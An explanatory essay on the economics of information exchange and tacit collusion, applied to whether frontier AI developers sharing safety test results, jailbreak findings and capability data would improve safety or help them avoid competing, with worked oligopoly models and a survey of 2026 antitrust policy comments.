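# Information sharing and tacit collusion among frontier AI developers

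## How rivals can avoid competing, and where information comes in

Economists use the term "information exchange" for any arrangement or habit by which rival firms learn each other's data. The firms may tell one another directly, report to a third party such as a trade association, or publish the data. Economists have studied the practice since the 1960s, mostly in industries like cement, steel and air travel. It can help a market work well or help sellers keep prices high, depending on what firms share and with whom. Which effect it has is now also a question for frontier developers, the few companies whose best AI models are among the most capable in existence.

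Suppose four of these companies start telling each other, or the public, how capable their next models are and how they test them for dangerous behaviour. A developer that learns how a rival caught a model deceiving its testers can run the same check on its own model, but it also learns how far along the rival is. If the rival is well behind, the developer may see no need to cut its prices, or it may spend another two months testing before release. The industry could therefore end up safer, less competitive, or both, as it would if a developer used the reduced competitive pressure to test for longer.

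### Few sellers

A market with four sellers is an oligopoly, meaning it has so few sellers that each must consider how the others will respond. Economists have two standard models of how firms in an oligopoly behave when they compete without restraint. In Cournot competition (after Augustin Cournot, 1838), firms choose quantities and the market sets the price. In Bertrand competition (after Joseph Bertrand, 1883), firms choose prices and buyers decide how much to buy from each.

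Bertrand and Cournot competition can give very different results. For example, four firms might make identical products at a cost of 20 each, for buyers who would take 120 in total if the product were free and one fewer for each increase of 1 in the price. Under Bertrand competition, any firm charging more than 20 loses all its customers to a firm charging slightly less, so the price falls to 20 and nobody makes a profit. Under Cournot competition, each firm does best to make 20 units when the other three do the same, so the price settles at 40 and each firm earns a profit of 400. A monopolist would sell only 50 units, at 70 each, and earn 2,500. If the four firms could act together as a monopolist and split the profit equally, each would earn 625.

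The Cournot firms earn their 400 without colluding, so healthy profits in a market with few sellers are weak evidence of collusion. In *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission, Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003) distinguish this kind of market power, which comes from each firm pursuing its own interest, from collusion. Which model fits may also depend on the time horizon. In the Swedish Competition Authority's *The Pros and Cons of Information Sharing* (2006), the economist Xavier Vives gives the example of petrol stations in a small town, which compete on price from day to day and on sites and capacity over the years. AI developers look similar, since they can change the price of a model overnight, but the data centres that limit how much they can sell take far longer to build.

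### With and without an agreement

Rivals collude explicitly when they hold back from competing under an agreement they have communicated, and tacitly when they hold back without any agreement because each expects the others to retaliate if it competes. In *Tacit Collusion in Oligopoly*, Green, Marshall and Marx (2013) add that firms have to both start a collusive arrangement and run it, and may need to talk for one but not the other. If firms talk once to set up the arrangement and afterwards only watch each other, economists call it explicit collusion, but lawyers may well call it a tacit agreement.

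The usual example of tacit collusion is two petrol stations that can each see the other's price and change their own at once. Neither gains by undercutting, because the other will match the cut immediately, and both can work this out without talking. Yet Green and colleagues recount that Canadian investigators found petrol retailers phoning each other to agree on prices and on when to raise them. Presumably the retailers had been making less than they could without talking. That would fit the model in Harrington (2011), *A Theory of Tacit Collusion*, where every firm knows that the others will match a price rise but not who should go first or how high the price should go. Prices in the model rise, but not as far as they would under the best collusive arrangement.

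Competition law mostly punishes agreements and leaves parallel conduct alone. A firm cannot help noticing its rivals' prices, and a court that ordered it to ignore them would have to tell it what to charge instead. Judge Richard Posner similarly warned in a 2015 American case over text-message prices that banning tacit collusion would turn antitrust law into something like the price regulation of public utilities, Courthouse News reported.

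### When holding back pays

No court enforces a cartel contract, so an agreement between rivals, spoken or unspoken, lasts only as long as each firm finds it profitable to keep. A single condition therefore covers both kinds, and Ivaldi and colleagues derive it for Bertrand competition with identical products. The threat of a permanent return to ordinary competition deters firms from breaking the agreement, an idea that goes back to Friedman's *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (1971).

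Let n equal firms charge the monopoly price and split the monopoly profit Π in every period. Let δ, the discount factor, be the value today of one unit of profit next period, a number between 0 and 1. (If money earns interest at a rate R per period, δ = 1/(1 + R).) A firm that sticks to the high price earns its share now and in every later period:

Π/n × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = (Π/n) / (1 − δ)

A firm that cheats undercuts the others by a penny, takes every customer and earns the whole of Π for one period. Then cooperation ends for good, the price falls to cost, and the cheat earns nothing from there on. Sticking is at least as good as cheating if

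(Π/n) / (1 − δ) ≥ Π, which simplifies to δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

Whether rivals can avoid competing depends on the number of firms, not the size of the market. It is harder with more firms, because each has a smaller share of the market to protect and more to gain by taking the others' shares.

| Firms | Each firm's share of the profit | Lowest δ at which collusion holds | Highest interest rate per period |
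|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0.50 | 100% |
| 4 | 25% | 0.75 | 33% |
| 10 | 10% | 0.90 | 11% |

The exact figures depend on the Bertrand set-up. If the four firms from the earlier example choose quantities instead, and return to their Cournot profit of 400 each after a breach, a firm that cheats can earn at most about 977 in the one period before the punishment starts. The threshold then drops from 0.75 to 0.61, because the much smaller gain from cheating outweighs the milder punishment.

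Either way, these thresholds are suspiciously easy to meet. At an interest rate of 10% a year, with rivals who take a year to respond, δ is 0.91, which is enough for eleven firms in the Bertrand case. With rivals who respond within a month, δ is 0.992, and 126 firms could hold the monopoly price for ever. Markets with 126 equal sellers do not behave like that. The arithmetic takes for granted that every firm knows what the collusive price is and that all of them notice a breach after one period, and real firms often know neither thing. (A cheat who stays hidden for longer also keeps the whole profit for longer, which pushes the threshold up.)

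### Settling terms, spotting cheats, punishing them

Stigler (1964), in *A Theory of Oligopoly*, asked why large groups of sellers fail to collude, even though sellers would always earn most by acting together as a monopolist, however many there are. His answer was that they cannot police the arrangement, and that policing is "a problem in the theory of information". The OECD's *Information Sharing in Competition Policy* (2026), a background note for competition officials, builds on Stigler and lists three things colluding firms must do: reach a common understanding, detect any firm that departs from it, and punish that firm credibly.

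Settling on terms is hard. Once δ is above the threshold, the firms in the basic model can sustain any price between cost and the monopoly price, and the theory does not determine which one they will choose. Farrell points out in *The Oligopoly Problem, Trigger Strategies, and "Coordinated Effects"* that standard game theory assumes the firms have an understanding and does not show how they reached it. Real sellers also face customers who differ in how much they buy and how urgently, so, as Stigler pointed out, colluding firms have to agree on a structure of prices and on how finely to divide it. Firms that know each other's costs and plans can narrow down the terms that all of them might accept.

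Cheating is hard to detect because sellers hide it. Stigler calculated that if each secret discount has a 1% chance of being discovered by a rival, a seller who gives 100 of them has a 63% chance of exposure, and one who gives 1,000 is practically certain to be found out. Secret cuts therefore go to a handful of large buyers, and rivals see only that their own sales have dropped, which could be due to cheating or bad luck. Carlton and Peltzman (2010), in *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly*, compare this to a dice game in which a player expects to lose 15 rounds in 50 and loses 20. That gives the player little reason to suspect cheating, but 400 losses in 1,000, at the same rate, is nearly seven standard deviations from what a fair die would give. Sellers without data have to wait for the long run of losses. Information helps most when it lets sellers see each other's sales figures,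 because they then know at once whether everybody's orders fell or only their own.

Information helps less with punishing firms that cheat. Ivaldi and colleagues set two requirements for punishment: the cheat must lose enough to regret cheating, and retaliating must still be in the other firms' interest once the cheating has happened. The OECD notes that data can speed up the response. Figures for each product or region can also let firms target the cheat's customers without changing prices elsewhere. But a firm with no spare capacity cannot flood the market however much it knows, and a price war also costs the firms that start it.

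### Sorting the exchanges

Different kinds of information help with each of these tasks. *Fighting collusion by regulating communication between firms* (Kühn, 2001) argued that competition authorities should concentrate on the types of communication most likely to help firms collude, and economists have since drawn up fairly stable lists of these types. Vives ranks private talk about future plans and individual firms' data on prices and quantities as the riskiest, followed by individual firms' data on costs and demand, and then aggregate data.

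Firms can use information about future plans to settle on terms, and records of recent sales and prices to catch cheats, though the records lose that use as they age. Information about the past also tends to be easier to verify. An auditor can check past sales against invoices, but a firm that announces a price rise for March can drop the idea in February. Even so, Vives reports that in laboratory games with repeated play, communication tends to move prices towards the collusive level. Even unverifiable sales reports can be useful to a cartel if reliable figures turn up later, according to work by David Spector that the OECD summarises. An announcement that binds the seller to its customers is different, because buyers can plan around it.

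Sharing only aggregate figures may be a good safeguard when there are many firms. With two firms it is worthless, because each can subtract its own figure from the total to get the other's. With four, each learns the combined figure for the other three, which is enough to show that somebody is selling more than expected but not who. Vives gave aggregate data a low ranking in 2006, but that ranking now needs a qualification. In 2020, Yu Awaya and Vijay Krishna showed, in a model with secret price cuts, that aggregate sales figures can support almost perfect collusion when firms can infer enough from them about their rivals' conduct.

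Economists worry more about private exchanges of information than public ones, mainly because customers don't benefit from the private ones. *Sharing too much?* (2018), by the economics consultancy Oxera, adds that buyers and new entrants cannot disrupt coordination they cannot see. But rivals also read what a firm publishes, and the OECD warns that detailed, regular or forward-looking public statements can still help them coordinate.

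The remaining distinction is by subject, such as prices, costs or technology. Most lists rank prices as the most sensitive, with output and capacity equally sensitive where firms compete on quantity. Costs matter less directly, though knowing them can help firms tell a rival's price cut that reflects lower costs from an attempt to steal customers. Oxera and the OECD both rank technical standards and safety records much lower, but the OECD does so only if the information has no connection to the things on which firms would coordinate. A chemical company's accident record easily meets that condition, but the results of danger tests on an unreleased AI model may not, because they also show how capable the model is, and capability is a large part of what AI developers compete on.

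Information sharing among AI developers can be viewed in four ways. It may make markets work better by giving firms more information for their decisions. It may help rivals collude. AI developers may compete too hard to collude, whatever they tell each other. Or some coordinated restraint may be good, even if it closely resembles what competition law exists to prevent.

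## The view that sharing makes markets work better

A firm may share data with its rivals only to get a better idea of how much to produce, with no plan to collude. In the 1980s economists built a series of models of what sharing does in that case. The firms in these models compete only once, so they can't sustain tacit collusion by threatening to punish each other later. Each firm chooses the quantity or price it expects to be most profitable, and sharing changes only the information it uses to choose.

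Even then, sharing does not always help. The effect depends on whether firms compete on quantity (Cournot) or price (Bertrand), and on the type of information. The information may be about something that affects all firms alike, such as total demand for AI models (common value), or something particular to one firm, such as its cost of running its own model (private value).

### News about demand

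Suppose two firms make the same product at no cost and choose quantities q₁ and q₂. The price is a + s − q₁ − q₂, where a is the average level of demand and s is a shock with mean zero and variance 36, such as +6 or −6 with equal probability. Firm 1 sees the shock before it chooses its quantity. Firm 2 knows only the probabilities.

Firm 1 earns (a + s − q₁ − q₂) × q₁, which is highest at q₁ = (a + s − q₂)/2. At that quantity the price works out equal to q₁, so firm 1's profit is q₁². Firm 2 has to plan for an average shock of zero, so it makes the ordinary Cournot quantity, a/3. Firm 1 therefore makes

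q₁ = (a + s − a/3)/2 = a/3 + s/2

Squaring this and taking the average gives a profit of a²/9 + 36/4, since the term with a single s averages to zero. Without the shock the profit would be a²/9, so the shock adds 9 to firm 1's average profit. Firm 2 sells a/3 units at a price that also averages a/3, so its average profit doesn't change. Consumers' surplus (what buyers would have paid, less what they did pay) is half the square of the total quantity, 2a/3 + s/2, so the shock adds half of 36/4, or 4.5, to the average surplus.

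If firm 1 tells firm 2 about the shock, both make (a + s)/3 and earn (a + s)²/9. The shock is now worth 36/9 = 4 to each firm. Total quantity is 2(a + s)/3, which raises the consumers' gain to half of 4 × 36/9, or 8.

Firm 1 would rather not share what it knows about demand, because sharing lowers its gain from 9 to 4. Firm 2 cannot afford to pay it to share, because sharing also lowers the firms' combined gain from 9 to 8. When demand is strong, firm 1 wants to sell more, but if it tells firm 2, firm 2 produces more too. Consumers benefit from the extra output.

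### News about costs

Now suppose demand is fixed and the shock affects firm 1's costs. Firm 1 pays s per unit, where s again has an average of zero and a variance of 36, and firm 2 still pays nothing. (s can be negative if it stands for the gap between firm 1's cost this year and its usual cost.) Firm 1's best quantity is (a − s − q₂)/2, and its profit is again the square of that quantity.

If firm 1 keeps its cost secret, firm 2 produces a/3 and firm 1 produces a/3 − s/2. As before, firm 1 gains 9, firm 2 gains nothing and consumers gain 4.5.

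If firm 1 reveals its cost, firm 2 responds with q₂ = (a − q₁)/2. Solving the two equations together gives

q₁ = (a − 2s)/3 and q₂ = (a + s)/3

Firm 1 gains 4 × 36/9 = 16 and firm 2 gains 36/9 = 4. The total quantity is (2a − s)/3, so consumers gain half of 36/9, or 2.

This time firm 1 wants to share its cost. When firm 1's cost is low, firm 2 produces less. When it is high, firm 2 takes some of firm 1's sales, but firm 1 was earning little on those. Production shifts to whichever firm is cheaper, and the total gain rises from 13.5 to 22. Consumers still lose. They benefit from price swings because they can buy more when the price is low, and the price now moves by only a third of the cost shock instead of half.

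### Competing on price

The demand result for the firms reverses when they compete on price. If their products were identical, the price would fall to cost whatever the firms knew, so the products have to differ a little. Suppose firm 1 sells a + s − p₁ + p₂/2 units at price p₁, firm 2's sales follow the same formula with the prices swapped, and neither firm has any costs. Firm 1's best price is then (a + s + p₂/2)/2, and its profit is the square of that price.

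If firm 1 keeps the demand shock secret, firm 2 charges 2a/3 and firm 1 charges 2a/3 + s/2, so firm 1 gains 9 and firm 2 gains nothing. If firm 1 shares it, both charge 2(a + s)/3 and each gains 4 × 36/9 = 16. News of strong demand makes firm 2 raise its price, which sends customers to firm 1. Consumers' gain falls from 58.5 to 32, because firm 2 no longer leaves its price alone when buyers are keenest. (Consumers' surplus here is two-thirds of q₁² + q₂² + q₁q₂.)

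| What firm 1 learns about, and how firms compete | Firm 1's gain | Firm 2's gain | Consumers' gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand, on quantity | 9 → 4 | 0 → 4 | 4.5 → 8 | 13.5 → 16 |
| Its own cost, on quantity | 9 → 16 | 0 → 4 | 4.5 → 2 | 13.5 → 22 |
| Demand, on price | 9 → 16 | 0 → 16 | 58.5 → 32 | 67.5 → 64 |

The last row uses a different demand curve, so its figures can be compared only with each other. Sharing raises the total in both Cournot cases, but consumers gain in only one of the three cases.

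### A general rule, with an exception

In most published models, each firm has its own imperfect forecast, but the pattern is the same. Novshek and Sonnenschein (1982) studied two Cournot firms facing uncertain demand, and Clarke (1983), Gal-Or (1985) and Li (1985) extended the analysis to more firms. Kirby (1988), in *Trade associations as information exchange mechanisms*, summarizes their finding that Cournot firms are never strictly better off pooling their information about demand. Vives (1984) compared Cournot with Bertrand competition for differentiated products. Shapiro (1986) showed that Cournot firms do gain from exchanging cost data.

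Raith's *A General Model of Information Sharing in Oligopoly* (1996) brought most of these results together. Currarini and Feri, in *Information sharing in oligopoly*, explain them through what rivals learn when a firm discloses something. Rivals' response helps the disclosing firm if they learn about that firm's profits. If they learn about their own profits, their response helps the disclosing firm when firms compete on price and hurts it when they compete on quantity (Cournot competition). Rivals learn about both from news about common demand, and for Cournot firms the harm outweighs the benefit.

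If each of four developers already knew its own demand exactly, a developer that disclosed its demand would tell the others nothing about their own sales, and disclosure would be profitable even if all four demands rose and fell together. Whether the information concerns demand or cost therefore does not itself determine whether sharing it is profitable.

Gal-Or showed in 1986 that private costs under price competition are an exception. In the price example, if the shock hits firm 1's cost instead of demand, revealing it cuts firm 1's gain from 9 to 7.84. When a firm reveals a low cost, its rival responds by cutting prices, and the firm loses sales just when they are most profitable.

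In all these models, firms decide whether to share information before they learn it. A firm that already has the information faces a different choice, at least if others can verify what it discloses. Under Cournot competition, the firm with the lowest cost reveals it so that rivals will produce less. Rivals then suspect that any silent firm has a higher cost, so the firm with the next-lowest cost reveals its cost too, and so on. Currarini and Feri add that this process can fail when rivals are unsure whether a firm knows its own cost. Safety tests might work similarly. Developers with good results would publish them, and readers would think worse of silent developers unless they could plausibly claim that they had never run the test.

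### Sharing as a sign of collusion

In a 1995 study of European industry, Kühn and Vives used these results to help identify collusion. Currarini and Feri explain in *Bilateral Information Sharing in Oligopoly* (2007) that where competing firms would have no reason to share, evidence that they do share is evidence of collusion. In the demand example, firm 1 loses 5 by sharing. But if a is 60, splitting a monopolist's profit equally would raise each firm's basic profit from 400 to 450, more than making up for that loss.

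The inference is sound only if firms would lose money by sharing honestly, and often they would not. Cournot firms gain by revealing their costs, and firms that compete on price gain by revealing what they know about demand. Even Cournot firms with information about demand may gain from a quid pro quo deal, in which only firms that contribute data receive any.

Suppose the two firms in the demand example take turns seeing the shock. Each gains 4.5 on average without sharing and 4 with it, so sharing leaves both slightly worse off. But if the products differ enough that an extra unit from one firm lowers the other's price by only half as much as it lowers that firm's own price, each firm produces (a + s)/2.5 when they share. Each then gains 36/6.25, or 5.76, so both earn more by sharing. The firm that sees the shock would still earn more in that turn by keeping quiet, so each firm's sharing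 has to be conditional on the other's.

With more firms, the products have to differ more for pooling to be profitable. In Raith's model with n firms, pooling is always profitable if that ratio (one half in the example) is below 2/(n + 1), and never profitable if it is above 2/(√n + 1). For four firms, the two limits are 0.40 and 0.67. Between the limits, whether pooling is profitable depends on how accurate the firms' forecasts are.

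Kirby found that rising costs can give firms another honest motive to share. If each extra unit costs more to make than the last, misjudging demand is expensive, and a better forecast can be worth the lost secrecy. By Kirby's formula, four firms whose forecasts score 0.7 on a scale of accuracy from 0 to 1 gain from pooling once the cost of an extra unit rises about two and a half times as fast as the price falls. AI developers might be in that position when their data centres are nearly full. In the model, consumers always gain on average too. Kirby offered this as an innocent explanation for why trade associations collect sales figures, which some share only with members that contribute.

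Two firms may also gain from privately exchanging information even when an industry-wide exchange would be unprofitable. Currarini and Feri show that when firms' forecasts are closely related, two firms that swap theirs also learn what the others probably expect, while the others learn nothing. If there are enough outsiders, the swap can be profitable even for Cournot firms with identical products.

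Vives also concluded, in the Swedish Competition Authority's 2006 volume, that an exchange of information cannot by itself prove collusion, because firms sometimes have their own reasons to share. The 1995 inference is probably weak for AI developers, who can change their prices overnight and sell models that differ. They might well want to swap demand forecasts without colluding. Such sharing could still hurt their customers, as it hurt consumers in the price example without any collusion. Vives likewise concluded that sharing often does harm where firms compete on price.

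### Research that rivals can reuse

The case for letting rivals share is stronger for research. Knowledge "spills over" when one firm's research helps others that did not pay for it, and firms that ignore this benefit tend to do too little research. In *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (1988), d'Aspremont and Jacquemin asked whether joint planning solves this problem. In their model, two firms first choose how much research to do, separately or together, and then compete by choosing how much to produce.

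Research by firm 1 that cuts its own unit cost by 1 also cuts firm 2's by β, a number between 0 and 1. Under Cournot competition with the demand curve used earlier, firm 2 makes

q₂ = (a − 2 × firm 2's cost + firm 1's cost)/3

Firm 1's research therefore changes firm 2's quantity by (2β − 1)/3. If β is above one half, this change is positive and each firm's research helps the other on balance, so firms that plan their research together do more of it and output rises. If β is below one half, research mostly takes sales from the other firm, so firms that plan together do less of it.

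For example, suppose a exceeds the firms' starting cost by 70, and a firm has to spend x² on research to cut its cost by x. If β is 1, joint planning raises each firm's own contribution to cutting costs from 10 to 28 and total output from 60 to 84. If β is 0, it lowers the contribution from 20 to 8.75 and total output from 60 to 52.5.

With the same figures, suppose the firms share all their findings but still decide separately how much research to do, so that β rises from 0 to 1. Each firm cuts its own contribution from 20 to 10 because its rival now benefits equally. Each still ends up with a cost reduction of 20, half of it from the other firm's work, and output stays at 60. The firms save money on research, but buyers gain nothing. An agreement to share safety findings could similarly leave each developer waiting for the others to do the work.

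For safety techniques, β seems close to 1. A rival can use a developer's test for deception without making it less effective for that developer. The same is true of knowledge about a new failure, such as a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model past its safeguards). If four developers' models share a flaw and each developer has an independent 30% chance of finding it, sharing what they find raises each developer's chance of knowing about the flaw from 30% to 76%.

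A developer that finds a flaw may even benefit when a rival fixes it, since an accident at one company could bring distrust or regulation on all of them. But if customers choose or pay more for models that resist manipulation, a developer that shares its method loses an advantage, so it has the same reason to keep the method secret as it has with any other valuable product improvement.

### The case for protecting safety sharing

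*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that developers should share safety methods and reports of incidents and near misses, test each other's models, and pool computing power for safety work. This would spread good techniques faster, save developers from repeating each other's work, and expose problems that a company might miss in its own model. Felstead expects developers to keep competing in other ways, and worries that US antitrust law will deter them from cooperating.

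The main example is a 2025 exercise in which OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026), Felstead suggests that fear of antitrust scrutiny may have kept unreleased models out of the exercise. That is possible, but both companies also had a commercial reason not to show a competitor their next product.

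The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and Department of Justice withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. In February 2026 they asked the public what new guidance should cover, and listed information and data sharing as a possible topic. Several organisations asked for safe harbours, which are conditions under which the agencies would normally not challenge a collaboration.

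The International Center for Law and Economics (ICLE) makes the most direct argument from spillovers. It argues that a company does too little research because it cannot capture the full value of that research, and it cites work by Kamien, Muller and Zang showing that cooperation on research can raise total welfare. It also cites a Bloomberg report from April 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information to detect attempts to copy their models, but were unsure how much the law allowed them to share. The Bloomberg report is better evidence that legal doubt affects cooperation than the joint tests are, though it concerns protecting the companies' products more than the public.

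*Comments of the Competitive Enterprise Institute* (2026) asks for a safe harbour specifically for AI safety and security. CEI, a free-market research group, says the agencies' 2014 statement on sharing cybersecurity information covers technical details such as threat signatures but does not adequately cover newer problems such as jailbreaks and corrupted training data. CEI also wants to protect cooperation on hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact. The spillover argument is weaker for hallucinations because customers care a lot about accuracy, so a developer that solved the problem would have good commercial reasons to keep the solution to itself.

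ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* make a broader case for information sharing and do not discuss AI safety. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, calls sharing between competitors "overwhelmingly procompetitive" and wants the agencies to restore an earlier safe harbour as a starting point. That safe harbour required that a third party collect the data, that the data be more than three months old, and that each statistic draw on at least five firms, none of which supplied more than a quarter of it. These conditions suit industry statistics better than safety warnings, because four frontier developers could not meet the five-firm condition and a three-month-old warning about a jailbreak may come too late.

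ICLE's proposal has a similar problem. Its safe harbour for joint research would cover only firms with a combined market share of up to 25%, and the leading AI developers would probably exceed that together. They could still cooperate, but without the legal assurance that smaller firms would have. ICLE would protect the sharing of technical cyber-threat information regardless of market share, so the leading developers could still be covered when they warn each other about an attack.

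Supporters of safety sharing also accept limits on what developers may tell each other. ICLE would exclude current prices, output, capacity and business plans from its data-sharing safe harbour. CEI endorses a list of exclusions by Alden Abbott, a former FTC general counsel, that covers agreements on price or output and any exchange of sensitive information that the collaboration does not need. ITIF concedes that sharing recent, strategic data about individual companies can harm competition. Felstead accepts that developers could be breaking the law if they agreed on a minimum price to pay for safety research or agreed to pause development, and does not want them exempted from antitrust scrutiny. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z, 2026) wants protection for sharing about AI evaluation and misuse but would still treat the exchange of future price, output and innovation plans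 as "highly suspect".

There is less agreement on whether cooperation needs a change in the law. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) supports a bill to stop antitrust law from deterring legitimate work on AI security risks. Most of the antitrust experts who responded to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption for developers that coordinate on safety, though many wanted clearer guidance from the agencies. One expert warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications".

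## The view that sharing helps rivals collude

Real rivals compete month after month, whereas firms in the one-off models of the 1980s compete only once. When competition is repeated, a firm can use the sales figures that help it plan its output to check whether the others are undercutting it. This second use worries most economists who distrust information sharing. Their argument starts from Stigler's idea that the problem for colluding firms is policing their agreement.

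### Secret discounts

Stigler expected that a group slow to detect secret price cuts would either set its price only a little above the competitive level, so that members gain little by undercutting it, or collude only where it can monitor them. If he was right, better data can help a group sustain a higher price as well as stay together.

Some customers change supplier every month for their own reasons, so each seller has to decide how many departures are suspicious. Stigler calculated this for ten sellers and a hundred buyers, 90% of whom normally stay with their supplier. A seller offering secret discounts could raise its sales by about 5% at the expense of each rival before that rival suspected anything, or roughly 50% across all nine. If the nine shared their sales figures, it could gain only about 29%. Sharing is less reliable than this suggests, though, because the seller giving the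 discounts may be in the group and report false figures.

Some buyers make policing easier. Governments often open sealed bids in public, which shows every seller exactly who undercut whom, so Stigler predicted that collusion would work best against them. It should work worst where the large buyers keep changing, as in construction. A government survey of American steel prices in 1939 fits the general idea: mills gave bigger discounts on products where the prices buyers paid varied more. One very large buyer refused to tell the surveyors what it paid, because it wanted to protect the mills that had given it discounts. (Stigler did not think his evidence amounted to strong support for the theory.)

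AI developers publish price lists for small customers and can negotiate privately with large ones. By this reasoning, they would find it easier to collude on published prices than on negotiated ones. The OECD adds that disclosure has the least effect where rivals can already see each other's conduct, so exchanging contract terms would matter far more than exchanging price lists.

Stigler also extended the theory to competition on things other than price. Colluding firms then need a policy that they all recognise as best for the group and a way to see when somebody departs from it. He gave support for a favourable law as an example of a clear common policy and the direction of research as an example of a hopelessly vague one. An agreement between AI developers to delay their releases would at least be easy to police, because launches are public. An agreement to slow research would be much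 harder to police, because a developer can train a model for months without telling anyone.

### Price wars that nobody started

Edward Green and Robert Porter built a full model of this policing problem in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984). Firms choose how much to produce and see the market price, but not each other's output. The price also depends on demand, which varies randomly. The firms hold back output as long as the price stays above an agreed trigger. If it falls below the trigger, they all return to ordinary competition for a fixed time, then hold back output again.

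No firm in the model ever cheats, but weak demand sometimes pushes the price below the trigger and starts a price war. Even though all the firms know that nobody cheated, they have to go through with the price war, because cheating would be profitable if low prices went unpunished.

Jean Tirole's textbook *The Theory of Industrial Organization* (1988) has a simpler version in which firms choose prices and demand sometimes vanishes for a whole period. A firm that sells nothing can't tell whether there were no buyers or a rival undercut it. Suppose there are four firms, the discount factor δ is 0.98 a month, and demand vanishes in one month out of 20. Let Π be the industry's monopoly profit in a normal month, T the length of a price war in months, and V the value to one firm of being in the collusive phase. Then

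V = 0.95 × (Π/4 + δV) + 0.05 × δ × δ^T × V

A firm that cheats takes the other three-quarters of Π for a month but has to wait T months for collusion to resume. It has no reason to cheat if

δ × (1 − δ^T) × V ≥ ¾Π

The shortest price war that satisfies this lasts four months. Each firm's profits are then worth about 10Π, compared with 11.9Π if the firms could always recognise a genuine slump, so false alarms cost them 16% of their profits.

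Suppose the firms exchange order figures, which prove in four slumps out of five that demand had vanished. The chance that a collusive month ends in a price war falls from one in 20 to one in 100, and false alarms cost the firms only 4%. Buyers lose most of the months of low prices they used to get. If demand vanished in more than 23% of months, the firms couldn't collude without such data, because even the threat of a permanent price war would not deter cheating.

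Price wars sustain collusion in this market, but an outsider could easily mistake them for competition. If an exchange of data nearly ended the price wars, the outsider would think the industry was settling down.

### How long a cheat can hide

Data can also shorten the time a cheat goes unnoticed. The earlier condition for collusion, δ ≥ 1 − 1/n, assumed that rivals notice a price cut after one period. Suppose instead that they need L periods, the detection lag. A firm that cheats then earns the whole monopoly profit in each of those periods before the price falls to cost:

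Π × (1 + δ + … + δ^(L−1)) = Π × (1 − δ^L)/(1 − δ)

A firm that sticks to the high price still earns (Π/n)/(1 − δ). Sticking is at least as good as cheating if 1/n ≥ 1 − δ^L, or

δ^L ≥ 1 − 1/n

A monthly δ of 0.98 could represent interest of 1% a month together with a 1% chance each month that something, such as a new competitor, ends the arrangement anyway. Four firms need δ^L to be at least 0.75. Since 0.98^14 is 0.754 and 0.98^15 is 0.739, the longest lag they can tolerate is 14 months. If the chance of such an event is 4% a month, δ falls to 0.95 and the longest tolerable lag falls to five months.

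| Firms | Longest lag if δ is 0.98 | Longest lag if δ is 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 34 months | 13 months |
| 3 | 20 months | 7 months |
| 4 | 14 months | 5 months |
| 6 | 9 months | 3 months |
| 10 | 5 months | 2 months |

Suppose the four firms sell on yearly contracts and need 18 months to be sure that a rival is undercutting them. At a δ of 0.98, they can't collude. If they start exchanging sales figures every quarter, the lag falls to three months, and as many as 17 firms could collude. But if the lag had been 12 months before the exchange, the four firms could already have colluded, and the exchange would have made no difference. An authority would therefore need a rough estimate of the lag without the exchange to judge the exchange's effect.

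This all-or-nothing result comes from Bertrand competition, where a higher collusive price raises the gain from cheating and the loss from punishment in the same proportion. If firms compete on quantity, the effect is more gradual. In the earlier example with four firms, the price was 40 under Cournot competition and 70 under monopoly. With δ at 0.98 a month, those firms can hold the price at 70 if the lag is two years or less. With a lag of three years, the highest price they can hold is about 62, and with five years, about 53. This is close to Stigler's point that a group with weak policing has to settle for a lower price.

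### Which conversations to ban

Kühn's 2001 paper turns this theory into advice for competition authorities. An authority can't usually tell from prices alone whether firms are colluding, because it would need to know their costs and what the competitive price would have been. For example, economists who studied the same price data from an American railway cartel of the 1880s reached very different conclusions about how the firms had behaved. Kühn therefore proposed fighting collusion indirectly, by banning types of communication that are very likely to help firms collude and that firms can give up with little loss of efficiency.

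Private talk about future prices and output is the clearest case. Suppose the four firms in the earlier example all charge 50 and earn 525 each a month under Bertrand competition. If they all charged 60, each would earn 600. A firm that raises its price to 60 alone loses all its customers, so if the others take a month to follow, it loses 525, seven times the extra 75 a month it hopes to gain. If it can first ask the others whether they would follow, it doesn't have to risk that loss to find out.

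Such talk can work even though no firm has to keep its word. If every firm expects the others to charge 60 and to retaliate against anyone who doesn't, charging 60 is in each firm's own interest. The conversation only has to settle which price they all expect. *Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion* (Cooper and Kühn, 2014) describes an experiment in which credible threats to punish cheating increased collusion more than any other kind of message.

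Records of each company's past prices and sales instead help colluding firms police their agreement. Members of the lysine cartel, which fixed the price of an animal feed additive in the 1990s, sent their sales volumes to an employee of one member, the Japanese company Ajinomoto. The employee compiled "scorecards" for the quarterly meetings, and a company that had sold more than its quota had to buy from those that had sold less. Firms also have innocent reasons to want sales data, mainly to forecast demand, but for that they mostly need the industry total. A ban on sharing company-level figures therefore does them little harm, as long as they can still get the total.

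Kühn was more lenient towards public statements that bind a firm to its customers. A company that publishes a price it must honour helps buyers compare offers and budget. It also can't use the announcement to test its rivals' intentions without risk, because it will lose sales if it raises its price and they don't follow. A press release saying that industry prices need to rise is also public, but it doesn't commit the company to any price.

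This view implies that authorities should ban firms from privately communicating about future prices and output, and from exchanging recent company-level prices and quantities. Firms could still share properly aggregated statistics and make binding public announcements. An authority can enforce the ban without proving that prices were too high, and meetings and messages provide better evidence than prices do.

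Later work suggests that the public part of this rule may be too lenient. An OECD paper from 2012 notes that a firm can announce a planned price rise or a capacity limit to give rivals a focal point, an obvious target for their expectations to settle on. The OECD's 2026 note describes work by Joseph Harrington and Lixin Ye, who showed that firms can collude by coordinating their list prices even when every large customer negotiates a discount. That would matter for AI developers, since a list price may be public and binding and still affect what large customers pay.

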